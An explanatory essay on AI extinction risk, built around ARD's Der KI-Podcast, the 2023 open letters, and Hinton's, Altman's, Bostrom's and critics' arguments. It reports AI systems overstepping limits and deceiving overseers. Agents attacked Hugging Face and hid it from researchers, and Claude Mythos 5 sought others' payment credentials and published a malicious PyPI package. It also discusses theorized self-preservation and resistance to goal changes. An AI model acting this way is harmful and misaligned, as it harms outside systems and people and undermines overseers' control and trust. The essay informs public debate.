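# Fritz Espenlaub and Der KI-Podcast on existential risk from AI

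## The podcast and the 2023 warnings about AI

*Der KI-Podcast* ("The AI Podcast") is a weekly German show about artificial intelligence, made for ARD, the network of Germany's regional public broadcasters. BR24, the news service of Bavaria's Bayerischer Rundfunk, produces it with Südwestrundfunk (SWR), the broadcaster for the south-west. The show's stated aim is to separate fact from hype. Gregor Schmalzried, Marie Kilg and Fritz Espenlaub host it, and Schmalzried also leads the team, according to his Accelerate Tomorrow speaker profile (*Gregor Schmalzried*).

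Espenlaub came to the subject from economics. He worked at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Paris before he trained as a journalist at Bayerischer Rundfunk, according to *Fritz Espenlaub*, a profile from the media conference Medientage. He reports on how AI affects society, the economy and work. In 2025 he hosted a podcast series about the investor Peter Thiel, and in 2026 Droemer published his book *Das Ende der Welt ist erst der Anfang* ("The End of the World Is Only the Beginning"). His agency, Marcel Hartges, lists the book in its own profile, also titled *Fritz Espenlaub*. Neither profile mentions technical work on AI systems.

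The written record of ten episodes from April to August 2024 consists of show notes, which are each episode's published description, chapter marks and links. One of the ten, from 14 May 2024, was about whether AI could kill us all, and Espenlaub presented some of the others. Show notes prove what an episode covered, but not what a host concluded.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. Superintelligence means an AI that is far better than humans at almost every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend, which is harder than it sounds because people seldom spell out everything they intend.

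A doomer is someone who thinks AI is likely to cause catastrophe or extinction, and the label is often mocking. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, calls Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, "Doomer Dario". The word blurs the difference between thinking extinction is likely and thinking it is possible enough to worry about.

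### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Two short texts brought the argument about AI and extinction to a wide public in the spring of 2023, a year before those episodes appeared.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale threats to humanity, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

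The signatories first argued that laboratories were racing to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". They warned of floods of propaganda, the loss of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace us, and the loss of control over civilisation. Only the last two dangers are existential. The letter also shifted the burden of proof to developers. It said they should build powerful systems only once they have good grounds for confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that the larger the possible effects, the stronger those grounds must be. OpenAI had written that independent review before training might "at some point" become important, and the signatories replied that this point had come.

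During the six-month pause, laboratories and outside experts were to draw up shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce, while policymakers set up regulators, tracking of large computing resources, watermarks for synthetic content and liability for harm. Research in general and the use of products already on the market could continue. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute proposed using the total computation in a training run as a rough measure of whether a model would be "more powerful than GPT-4" before it was trained. The institute also cited the precedent of biologists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA and then, at the 1975 Asilomar conference, agreed on rules for resuming them.

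Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI signed the letter, as did the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the language-model critic Gary Marcus. Three researchers from Google's DeepMind also signed, but The Decoder found nobody from OpenAI among the early names. The institute's page lists 31,810 signatures, though that number deserves some caution. Institute staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, Russell and others, and most signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. The institute conceded that not all of them agreed with every part. Some people also added false names before the institute tightened its checks.

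The laboratories did not stop, and when the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute collected new statements from Wozniak, Bengio, Russell and other signatories in its *Six Month Pause Expiry Press Release with Signatories* (2023).

By then, the people who ran the laboratories had signed a much shorter text. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released it on 30 May 2023. *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center explained that it kept the statement short because experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and it wanted to show how many of them took those risks seriously.

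Geoffrey Hinton is first on the list of signatories, followed by Bengio. The heads of three leading laboratories signed: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei of Anthropic. People with no stake in the industry also signed, including the climate scientist Alan Robock and Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament official.

Bengio, Russell and Mostaque signed both texts, but the two call for very different things. The pause letter specifies who must act, what they must stop, for how long, and who should step in if they refuse, so anyone could check six months later whether it had worked. The extinction statement specifies no actor, measure or deadline. A signatory can favour a ban on further development, an international inspectorate or simply more money for safety research, and can go on building AI. This openness let the center assemble a far more striking list of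 names, but readers can learn almost nothing from the list about what the signatories would give up to reduce the risk that worries them.

### Hinton's reasons

Hinton is a computer scientist whose work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He left Google in May 2023. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, which he said had acted very responsibly. TechSpot attributed his departure to "his AI fears", which is roughly right but broader than his own explanation. He had not signed the pause letter, which appeared while he still worked at Google.

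He had long assumed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, but he no longer thought so. He had also come to think that digital systems learn in a way that brains can't match. Thousands of copies of one model can each train on different data and then pool the results by exchanging their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. People have to pass on what they know by talking and writing, which is slow.

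Hinton argues that such a system could harm people because of its subgoals as well as its greater ability. Subgoals are intermediate aims that a system adopts because they help with its task. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) recounts an example Hinton gave the *Atlantic* in September 2026. Someone tells an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent concludes that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one works out that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world, and that they probably didn't mean for it to kill them.

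The example weakens the simplest version of the fear, because a more intelligent system would understand what people meant. It leaves open whether the system would care about that intention. Hinton thinks we might be safer with more intelligent systems if our well-being were their main concern. At present, he said, "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them". He expects such a system, without any malice, to protect its own survival, because it can't finish a task once it is switched off, and to take control from people, because that is often the quickest way to get things done. Giving a system the right main concern is the alignment problem, and the argument depends on the claim that developers don't yet know how to solve it.

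Hinton has taken a harder line since 2023. In 2025 he signed another letter from the Future of Life Institute, whose signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can proceed safely and strong public support for it. In September 2026, after a closed briefing for US lawmakers, he told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to act. Ma reports that he welcomed the companies' talk of slowing down but called it insufficient and asked for independent evaluators to test models. He compares regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes, which doesn't quite fit his wish to slow the whole field. When Kennedy asked him two months later whether AI might exterminate mankind, he saw "a significant chance of that" but added that people could still do a lot to prevent it.

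### How Altman could sign

Altman's signature is more puzzling, since his company was building the technology whose risks he ranked with nuclear war. He had published his reasoning eight days before the extinction statement in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written with his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever.

The three thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They accepted "the possibility of existential risk". To manage it, they proposed that the leading developers coordinate, perhaps by agreeing to limit how fast capabilities grow each year. They also proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect and audit any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. They called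 the technical problem of making a superintelligence safe "an open research question".

They then gave two reasons for building it at all. They expected it to lead to a much better world, with astonishing economic growth and help with problems that people can't solve alone. They also thought stopping would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They argued that because the rewards are huge, the cost of building falls every year and the number of builders is growing, a halt would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

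The signature and the job are therefore consistent if one accepts that superintelligence is coming anyway. If others will build it regardless, a careful company at the front may lower the danger. But every company can reason this way about its rivals, and when all of them do, they create the race they use to justify their work. Hinton makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. Kennedy writes that Hinton is glad the company warns of the danger but isn't convinced that it should keep going because China might otherwise get there first. Altman's own proposal also weakens his case somewhat, because an authority that could inspect every large project and restrict what it deploys would already have much of what it needs to stop one.

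His public tone has varied a lot since then. In mid-2025 he wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, a passage TechRadar later quoted. That November his company warned of "potentially catastrophic" risks if developers deployed superintelligence without strong alignment and control, as reported in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*.

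In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" in a post quoted in Gupta's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call* (2026). According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he expected the shift towards safety to require some sacrifice but said it would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

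On 30 November 2026 Altman went further and called for limits on "how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", which could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, also quotes him as saying he would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. In 2023 he had treated not building it as close to impossible. He and Brockman still call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the longer post accompanying the announcement. Landymore commented that it was a pity nobody was in a position to do something about it.

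### Objections to the warnings

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio, but he thinks both are wrong about existential risk from AI. LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023, responded to the extinction statement by saying that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist. He argued that until someone has a design for an AI even as capable as a dog, it is premature to discuss how to make one safe, and he compared doing so to asking in 1930 how to make a jet engine safe. He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate.

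The Future of Life Institute replies in its FAQs that it knows of no natural law that rules out machines as able as people at almost any task. It admits that it may be mistaken, but holds that the consequences would be profound if it is right. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, made the point with the example of pandemics, which the public also gave no thought before COVID-19, and added that institutions take time to build.

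The disagreement is about whether people can learn from failure. Engineers made jet engines safe by studying the ones that broke. If an AI failure could be existential, nobody would be left to study it, so waiting for a finished design is a worse policy than it was for jets. LeCun's point about design still has some merit, because it is hard to write useful safety rules for a machine whose workings nobody can describe.

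Sarah Spiekermann, a professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, asks for evidence instead. In *Sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025), an interview with the Austrian magazine *Profil*, she complained that none of the "gurus", including Hinton and Altman, had explained what in their data pointed to a coming superintelligence. She said the public credits them with deeper insight because they have access to things others can't follow.

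There is more evidence to show her now than in 2025. AI has since produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, so it is hard to keep treating superhuman ability as remote. As evidence about motive, Hinton points to a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People had told the agents to work out how to exploit a software flaw. By his account, the agents also cooperated and deceived the human researchers to hide what they had done. This is a real case of systems adopting harmful means that nobody had assigned, but it is far from a system setting out to remove humanity. The inference from one to the other still rests on argument.

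Other critics doubt the motives behind the warnings. A company that says its product could end the world is also telling investors and customers that the product is powerful, which may be mainly what they hear. Strict rules can also benefit a large company if its smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Musk added to the suspicion by signing the pause letter in the same month he founded his own AI company, xAI.

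In Germany, the author and columnist Sascha Lobo has accused those who warn of an AI apocalypse of being useful to the companies. His accusation concerns the effect of the warnings, so it can apply even to people who are sincere. Some evidence supports it. Investors put a lot of money into Anthropic's 2026 stock market offering despite Amodei's warnings. They were frightened and bought anyway, and one of the financiers Kennedy spoke to compared the mood to "the last plane out of Saigon". Altman's remark about maintaining confidence in American companies is also consistent with the accusation.

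Lobo's argument doesn't show that the warnings are false, because a claim can be useful to a company and still be true. Smoking causes cancer even if a tobacco firm profits from nicotine patches. The charge also fits some of those issuing warnings much better than others. The signatories of the pause letter asked for a halt, outside audits and legal liability, which makes advertising an unlikely motive. Hinton gave up his post. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee resigned days before Amodei's September essay and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Staff at several companies had already called for a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*.

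OpenAI's 2023 proposal is harder to classify. It would have exempted smaller companies and open-source projects from licences and audits, which counts against the theory that OpenAI wanted to shut out competitors. But it would also have exempted the products OpenAI was selling at the time.

That exemption leads to the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already doing. The first work cited in the pause letter is a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of large language models. Within days, they publicly objected that the letter dwelt on imagined future minds and passed over the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies.

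The Future of Life Institute answered that the two concerns "are not mutually exclusive" and that it had backed the EU's AI Act and other measures against present harms. Hendrycks likewise wants governments to deal with misuse and misinformation while they prepare for worse. The letter partly supports this view, because audits, watermarks and liability would help against fraud and discrimination today. The extinction statement contains no measures of this kind. OpenAI came close to what the critics fear when it wrote that the risks of current systems were in line with those of other internet technologies, and that a new international agency should concentrate on existential risk.

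Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from immediate harms, in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or disinformation, and those immediate harms remained the greater concern. However, the experiments measured the opinions of ordinary readers, and the critics' complaint is at least as much about where legislators and research funders put their time and money.

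## The May 2024 episode on whether AI could kill us all

ARD's *Der KI-Podcast* addressed the extinction question on 14 May 2024 in an episode called "AI Alignment: Könnte eine KI uns alle umbringen?" ("AI Alignment: Could an AI Kill Us All?"). Gregor Schmalzried and Marie Kilg hosted the episode, which runs 36 minutes and 36 seconds. Fritz Espenlaub appears only in the editorial credits, which list the same nine people for all ten episodes from April to August 2024, so his credit shows that he belonged to the team but not that he worked on this episode.

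According to the episode's description, some people think the greatest risk to humanity is a superintelligence that gets out of control and kills everyone. The hosts asked whether this view had merit and discussed it in four chapters of six to seven minutes each.

### The paperclip maximizer

The chapter that starts at 2:30 is about the fear of the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that destroys humanity while pursuing a harmless-sounding goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, so that its only goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) explains the reasoning behind such scenarios in more detail.

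Bostrom starts from what he calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and a system could have all of that and use it to count grains of sand. A critic can reply that a truly intelligent being would see that such a goal doesn't matter. Bostrom answers that even if there are moral truths that move anyone who fully understands them, a brilliant planner might lack whatever it takes to understand them. He argues only that such a mind is possible and leaves open how likely anyone is to build one.

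The system also has a reason to keep its goal. If its goal is to make paperclips, it can foresee that changing the goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so it will try to prevent the change. This assumes that the system has one clearly defined top goal, which is probably the easiest of the premises to doubt. Bostrom conceded that people may not have such a goal, and that his reasoning then need not apply to them. It may not apply to today's language models either, because developers shape them through training and don't write a goal into them.

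Bostrom makes a more general version of Hinton's point about subgoals. He expects many intelligent agents to seek survival, resources, better technology and greater intelligence, because these help with almost any final goal. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. Even an agent with a small goal may keep using more resources. Suppose it has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use further resources to check the count again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected payoff will keep checking as long as this doesn't take away from anything else it values. A critic can deny that real systems would behave like this, since a machine that only had to be 99% sure would stop checking once it was.

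The subgoals lead to conflict with humans because people might switch the system off, and because their bodies and everything they live on are material it could use. A critic can still deny that the system would be strong enough to win, or that fighting would serve it best. Bostrom grants that rivals of similar power would complicate the argument, and that in some situations a system might get the most paperclips by promoting human welfare. He worries that it would cooperate only as long as doing so helped it reach its goal.

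The thought experiment doesn't by itself imply that AI development should stop. In 2003 Bostrom himself concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect them from other dangers, such as weapons made with advanced nanotechnology.

### What alignment means

The next chapter, from 9:10, covers what alignment is. In Science Media Center Germany's *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023), the transcript of a press briefing on 1 December 2023, the ethicist Jessica Heesen of the University of Tübingen gave a useful example, though she thinks it absurd. Someone tells an AI to find a remedy for lung cancer, and it starts killing everyone, because without people there is no lung cancer.

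Killing everyone wouldn't meet even the literal request, since a remedy is supposed to leave the patient alive. The example works once someone translates the request into a number for the system to reduce, such as lung cancer cases per year. A new drug would reduce that number, but so would persuading people to give up smoking or killing all the smokers. Everyone involved would reject killing the smokers, but the goal as specified doesn't exclude it. If the developers then added a ban on killing, the system could stop doctors from screening patients, which would lower the count of diagnosed cases without reducing the disease, unless the developers had thought to forbid that too.

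In 2003, Bostrom suggested getting around bad wording by having the superintelligence work out what people really meant. The idea is sensible, and today's language models are already fairly good at guessing what a user means. But as in Hinton's carbon dioxide example, a system can understand the intention without aiming to fulfil it.

At the briefing, Marcus Liwicki of Luleå University of Technology in Sweden explained what OpenAI was doing about this. People judge a model's answers, and the company trains the model on their judgements. As a further step, AI helps people judge better, and the company eventually wants to automate alignment research itself. Liwicki was uneasy about automating this research because a system could drift from human values once people are no longer involved, although he thought this was still rather far-fetched.

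Heesen objected to the phrase "human values". She said that right-wing populists have human values too, and that for some people making a lot of money is a value. Holger Hoos, an AI researcher at RWTH Aachen University, agreed that one has to ask whose values a company uses. This objection holds even if the technical work fully succeeds, because a system that does exactly what its makers intend can still do great harm to everyone else.

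### Where the fear comes from

The show notes contain seven links. Four are about the extinction question, and all of these fit the chapter starting at 15:30, on where the fear of a super-AI comes from. The other three lead to news of OpenAI's GPT-4o model, a podcast on the European elections and an announcement of the show's live appearance.

One link is to a Deutschlandfunk Kultur article about the robot laws of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. The laws say that a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey orders unless they conflict with that rule, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two duties. Asimov is an odd person to blame for the fear, since Kirkus Reviews credits him with seeing robots as labour-saving devices when the pulp magazines mostly had metal monsters. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's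 Laws of Robotics*, also contrasts him with earlier writers who saw robotics as something to dread. His laws are better understood as an early proposal for alignment. The makers of Asimov's robots could put self-protection last because they had added it as a law. Nobody gets to make that choice for Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, which protects itself so that it can make paperclips.

Another link leads to the BBC's report of its December 2014 interview with the physicist Stephen Hawking. Dowe (2014) notes in *Is Stephen Hawking right?* that the conversation had touched on the new technology Hawking was using to communicate. Hawking said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", as quoted in AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014). He argued that such an AI would redesign itself faster and faster, and that humans, held back by slow biological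 evolution, couldn't compete. His argument explains how machines might overtake people, but explaining why they would then harm them requires something like Bostrom's subgoals.

The most hostile of the linked texts is about effective altruism, a movement whose members try to calculate how to do the most good. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, the philosopher Émile Torres treats it as one of seven overlapping ideologies that Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru call TESCREAL, after their initials. Others are transhumanism, which aims to re-engineer the human species, and longtermism, which gives priority to the people who might live in the far future. Torres, who took part in this movement for about a decade and now considers it dangerous, argues that doomers and those who want to speed up AI hope for the same utopia, in which technology makes people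 immortal and fills space with trillions of their descendants, but that doomers fear AI will prevent it.

Torres mainly objects to what this does to people alive today. In an example from Bostrom, there is a 1% chance that the future could hold 10^52 lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point then saves, on average, 10^52 × 0.01 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives. About 8 billion people are alive now, so almost anything done for them looks trivial. Torres thinks this reasoning can excuse terrible acts, and cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent doomer, who was willing to risk nuclear war to delay AI.

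That's a serious charge against longtermism, but it concerns how much extinction would matter, and the hosts were asking how likely it is. Even someone who gives no weight to the trillions of people not yet born has reason to care about the answer, because extinction would kill the 8 billion people alive today. Ozy Brennan's reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, also questions whether the TESCREAL label tells us anything.

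The remaining link, to the Canadian broadcaster CBC, is labelled "old stories and fears". Several old stories fit this description. *Golem in the age of artificial intelligence* (Vudka, 2020) describes the golem of Jewish legend as a clay figure that is meant to obey its makers but, in most versions, escapes their control and wreaks havoc. ANU Reporter names *Frankenstein* as the story people turn to when they think of creations turning on their creators. A column in the Taipei Times (2023) adds the sorcerer's apprentice and dates the anxiety about intelligent machines back two centuries. Goethe's version of the apprentice story comes closest to the paperclip maximizer, because the enchanted broom floods the house by fetching water as instructed, not by rebelling.

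This history doesn't settle whether the fear is justified. People told stories about great floods long before anyone could calculate a river's peak flow, and those stories are no argument against dykes. The history is a reason for care, since a familiar plot can make a scenario feel more probable than it is, and it would count heavily against anyone whose only evidence was a film. But Bostrom doesn't rely on the old plots, and he warns against imagining machines with human passions. Heesen asked at the briefing why a superintelligence should be malicious, and Bostrom would agree that it needn't be.

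### "Echte Gefahr oder Spinnerei?"

At 21:40, Schmalzried and Kilg turned to whether all this is a real danger or crazy talk. The show notes give the chapter's title and starting time, but not their answer.

The links include no research paper on alignment and neither of the open letters of 2023, so a listener who followed them would learn a lot about where the fear comes from and little about the technical case for it. These omissions are almost no evidence of what the hosts discussed, let alone what they concluded. The notes also have no link for the paperclip maximizer, though the hosts gave it a whole chapter, and Torres's article quotes the pause letter.

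At the December 2023 briefing, Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt said he wouldn't live to see artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any task a human can. He argued that too much was missing, and gave baking a pizza as an example. Hoos also thought AGI was far off. He said ChatGPT's ability to reason was very limited and proposed self-driving cars as a yardstick, adding that the trials in San Francisco no longer looked so good.

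The remark about San Francisco is out of date. In August 2024 ARD's own podcast reported that hundreds of robotaxis were driving around the city and anyone could use them. Kersting may still be right about the pizza, but a machine that can break into computers can be dangerous without hands.

Hoos didn't think people should relax just because AGI might be far off. He wanted a ban on research that aims at AGI, comparable to the German ban on human cloning. He saw no technical reason why progress should stop once machines reached human level, and he expected that an intelligent system could get around many of the safeguards built into it. He said people shouldn't wait until they find an asteroid that will hit in three years before they take asteroids seriously. Kersting replied that nobody discusses asteroid impacts as if they were as important as climate change. Hoos accepted that, and agreed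 that AGI must not dominate public debate. By the end, they disagreed more about how much attention the danger deserves than about the danger itself.

Heesen objected on different grounds. She said it was a complete mystery to her how the lung cancer scenario was supposed to work, and called it science fiction. She accepted that systems with some autonomy can get out of control, and wanted regulators to treat this as a matter of product safety, but she rejected the leap from such failures to everyone dying.

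There is now a well-documented case of the kind of failure she had in mind. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models were taking security tests that required them to find hidden text on a target machine. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them.

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. It needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When this failed, it found a free email service and published the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security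 company's database.

This looks a lot like Bostrom's subgoals. The model looked for money without being told to, because money would help with the task. Its written reasoning repeatedly described everything as a simulation. Anthropic had largely accepted that explanation in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), but changed its mind after rerunning parts of the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real. The hints made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might be doing harm, but hardly changed what it did.

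In other respects the case is quite unlike the paperclip maximizer. The model stopped when it got unambiguous proof that the internet was real. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight, and no goal beyond the exercise. Another model stopped its attack as soon as it realised where it was, though it continued in most reruns. In a simulated version, two newer models took harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The incidents are good evidence that a capable system can pursue a task recklessly, but they give no sign that such a system would fight to keep its goal. Anthropic was judging its own products, and has asked METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to investigate.

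METR has separately reviewed the company's wider claim about catastrophe. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that the expected harm from known misalignment was low, and that severe and pervasive undetected misalignment was very unlikely. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

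If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, that is reassuring only until the models improve. This makes it easier to understand how a leading researcher at the same company could put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

METR published a further review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), with much better access to the company's data. It deals with AI that takes over AI development, which is close to what Hawking feared in 2014. METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models to be low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

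## Espenlaub's own episodes and statements

Espenlaub co-hosted four episodes between 30 April and 18 June 2024, and his name appears on one chapter of a fifth. He didn't host the episode about extinction. None of these five is about a superintelligence killing everyone, though several touch on premises of that argument. The episode descriptions are unsigned, so their wording belongs to the team rather than any one host.

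### Counterfeit people

"Sollten wir künstliche Menschen verbieten?" ("Should We Ban Artificial People?") came out on 4 June 2024, three weeks after OpenAI presented GPT-4o. Espenlaub and Christian Schiffer, an editor on the podcast who also runs BR24's internet coverage, recorded it in front of an audience at TINCON, a festival on digital culture for young people.

According to the description on ARD's feed, chatbots sound so human because AI companies have noticed that a more lifelike chatbot creates more hype, and more hype brings in more money. The team suspected that this was also why GPT-4o had such a jokey, "almost flirty" voice. Espenlaub and Schiffer discussed with the audience where the fascination with humanlike AI comes from, and whether society should regulate companies that use it to sell products.

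This business doesn't depend on deceiving anyone. The episode links to an article in The Verge about teenagers who make friends with chatbots. A teenager can know that a friend is software and still get attached to it, come back every evening and find it hard to cancel the subscription.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had died that April, was more worried about people who don't know they are talking to an AI. The episode links to his essay *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, which the Atlantic published in May 2023. Dennett argues that forging money is a serious crime because it harms more people than the one left with a worthless note. If enough forged notes circulate, people stop trusting real ones. He thought AI systems that pass as human would do the same to conversation. People instinctively, almost irresistibly, treat anything that talks sensibly as if it had beliefs and wishes.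 If they can't tell which voices belong to real people, they will either let the fake ones manipulate them or stop listening to anyone. Dennett thought this put human freedom at stake, because democracy needs informed, attentive citizens.

He wanted to outlaw making counterfeit people and passing them on, with very harsh penalties. AI companies would have to watermark what their systems produce, and phones and computers would have to detect the mark and warn the user. His precedent was the pattern on banknotes that stops many photocopiers from copying them. He also wanted companies to be liable for any misuse of their products, and expected their insurers to insist on clear labels.

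The main objection is that nobody could enforce the ban. Forging a good banknote takes equipment and skill, but anyone can download a language model and run it without a watermark, and rewording a marked text can remove the mark. The law would restrain honest companies but not fraudsters. Dennett didn't expect a perfect system. Laws against forgery don't stop every forger, but they keep forged notes rare enough that most people never check their change. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a forger has to print every note, while someone with one unmarked model can run thousands of fake people at little cost.

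Liability is probably the stronger half of the proposal, since it applies to companies with a lot to lose. Those companies might not label their products voluntarily. An August 2024 episode with Kilg and Schmalzried linked to a report on a ChatGPT watermark that OpenAI had developed but not released. The rule in the EU's AI Act is much milder than Dennett's. It requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Neither rule would do much for the teenager, who already knows that the chatbot is an AI.

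The paperclip maximizer does harm because it pursues a goal nobody wanted it to have. A counterfeit person needs only ordinary conversational ability to do harm, and it can do so while working exactly as its owner intends. Alignment in the sense of obeying the user would make it more useful to a fraudster, and a duty to disclose would hardly restrain a superintelligence.

Dennett did see one way the systems could escape control. People will copy the versions that hold their attention best, so the most manipulative ones could spread without anyone planning it, much as successful organisms do. This requires neither superintelligence nor a goal of taking over. But it would be an existential risk only if people could never rebuild lost trust. Dennett's comparison with money gives little reason to think the loss would be permanent, since countries have recovered from ruined currencies.

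### Can a system that only predicts words be dangerous?

A week before the TINCON episode came out, Espenlaub and Schmalzried explained how language models work in "Wie funktioniert KI eigentlich?" ("How Does AI Actually Work?"), going through the letters of GPT (generative pre-trained transformer) one at a time.

A generative model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and can produce a whole essay this way.

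The model gets its probabilities from pre-training, in which it predicts each next token in a huge amount of real text. If it gave the correct token a probability *p*, its error is −ln *p*, so a probability of 1% gives an error of about 4.6 and one of 90% gives about 0.1. After each batch of text, the training program changes the model's weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller.

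The transformer is the network that does the calculating. Its main mechanism, attention, lets the model draw on earlier tokens and give more weight to those that matter. In "The dog chased the postman until it got tired", the model can connect "it" with "dog". The model repeats this process over many layers, so later layers can use relations that earlier ones found.

The journalist Eva Wolfangel said in an interview for bpb, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, that AI is "letztlich Statistik", or ultimately statistics. That is a fair description of systems that find patterns in data and use them to predict new cases, but it is little help in judging what such systems can do or whether they could be dangerous.

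The training target determines how developers score the model, but not what the model has to learn to score well. Suppose a text contains "417 × 38 =". A model that has never seen this calculation can't look up the answer, and word frequencies won't help much, so the reliable way to predict "15846" is to multiply. Something similar applies to predicting the corrected code after a bug report, or the diagnosis after a patient's symptoms. The podcast's description makes the same point more loosely when it says that a simple principle somehow results in machines that "seem to have an understanding of the world" often astonishingly close to ours. The word "seem" is sensibly cautious, but the danger doesn't depend on whether the understanding is real, because a system that can find a flaw in a bank's software is a threat to the bank either way.

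A model's words also have effects when other software carries them out. If a developer connects a model to a computer's command line, the next token can be part of an instruction to delete a file or send a payment. Claude Mythos 5 wrote its malicious package for PyPI one token at a time, just as it would write a poem.

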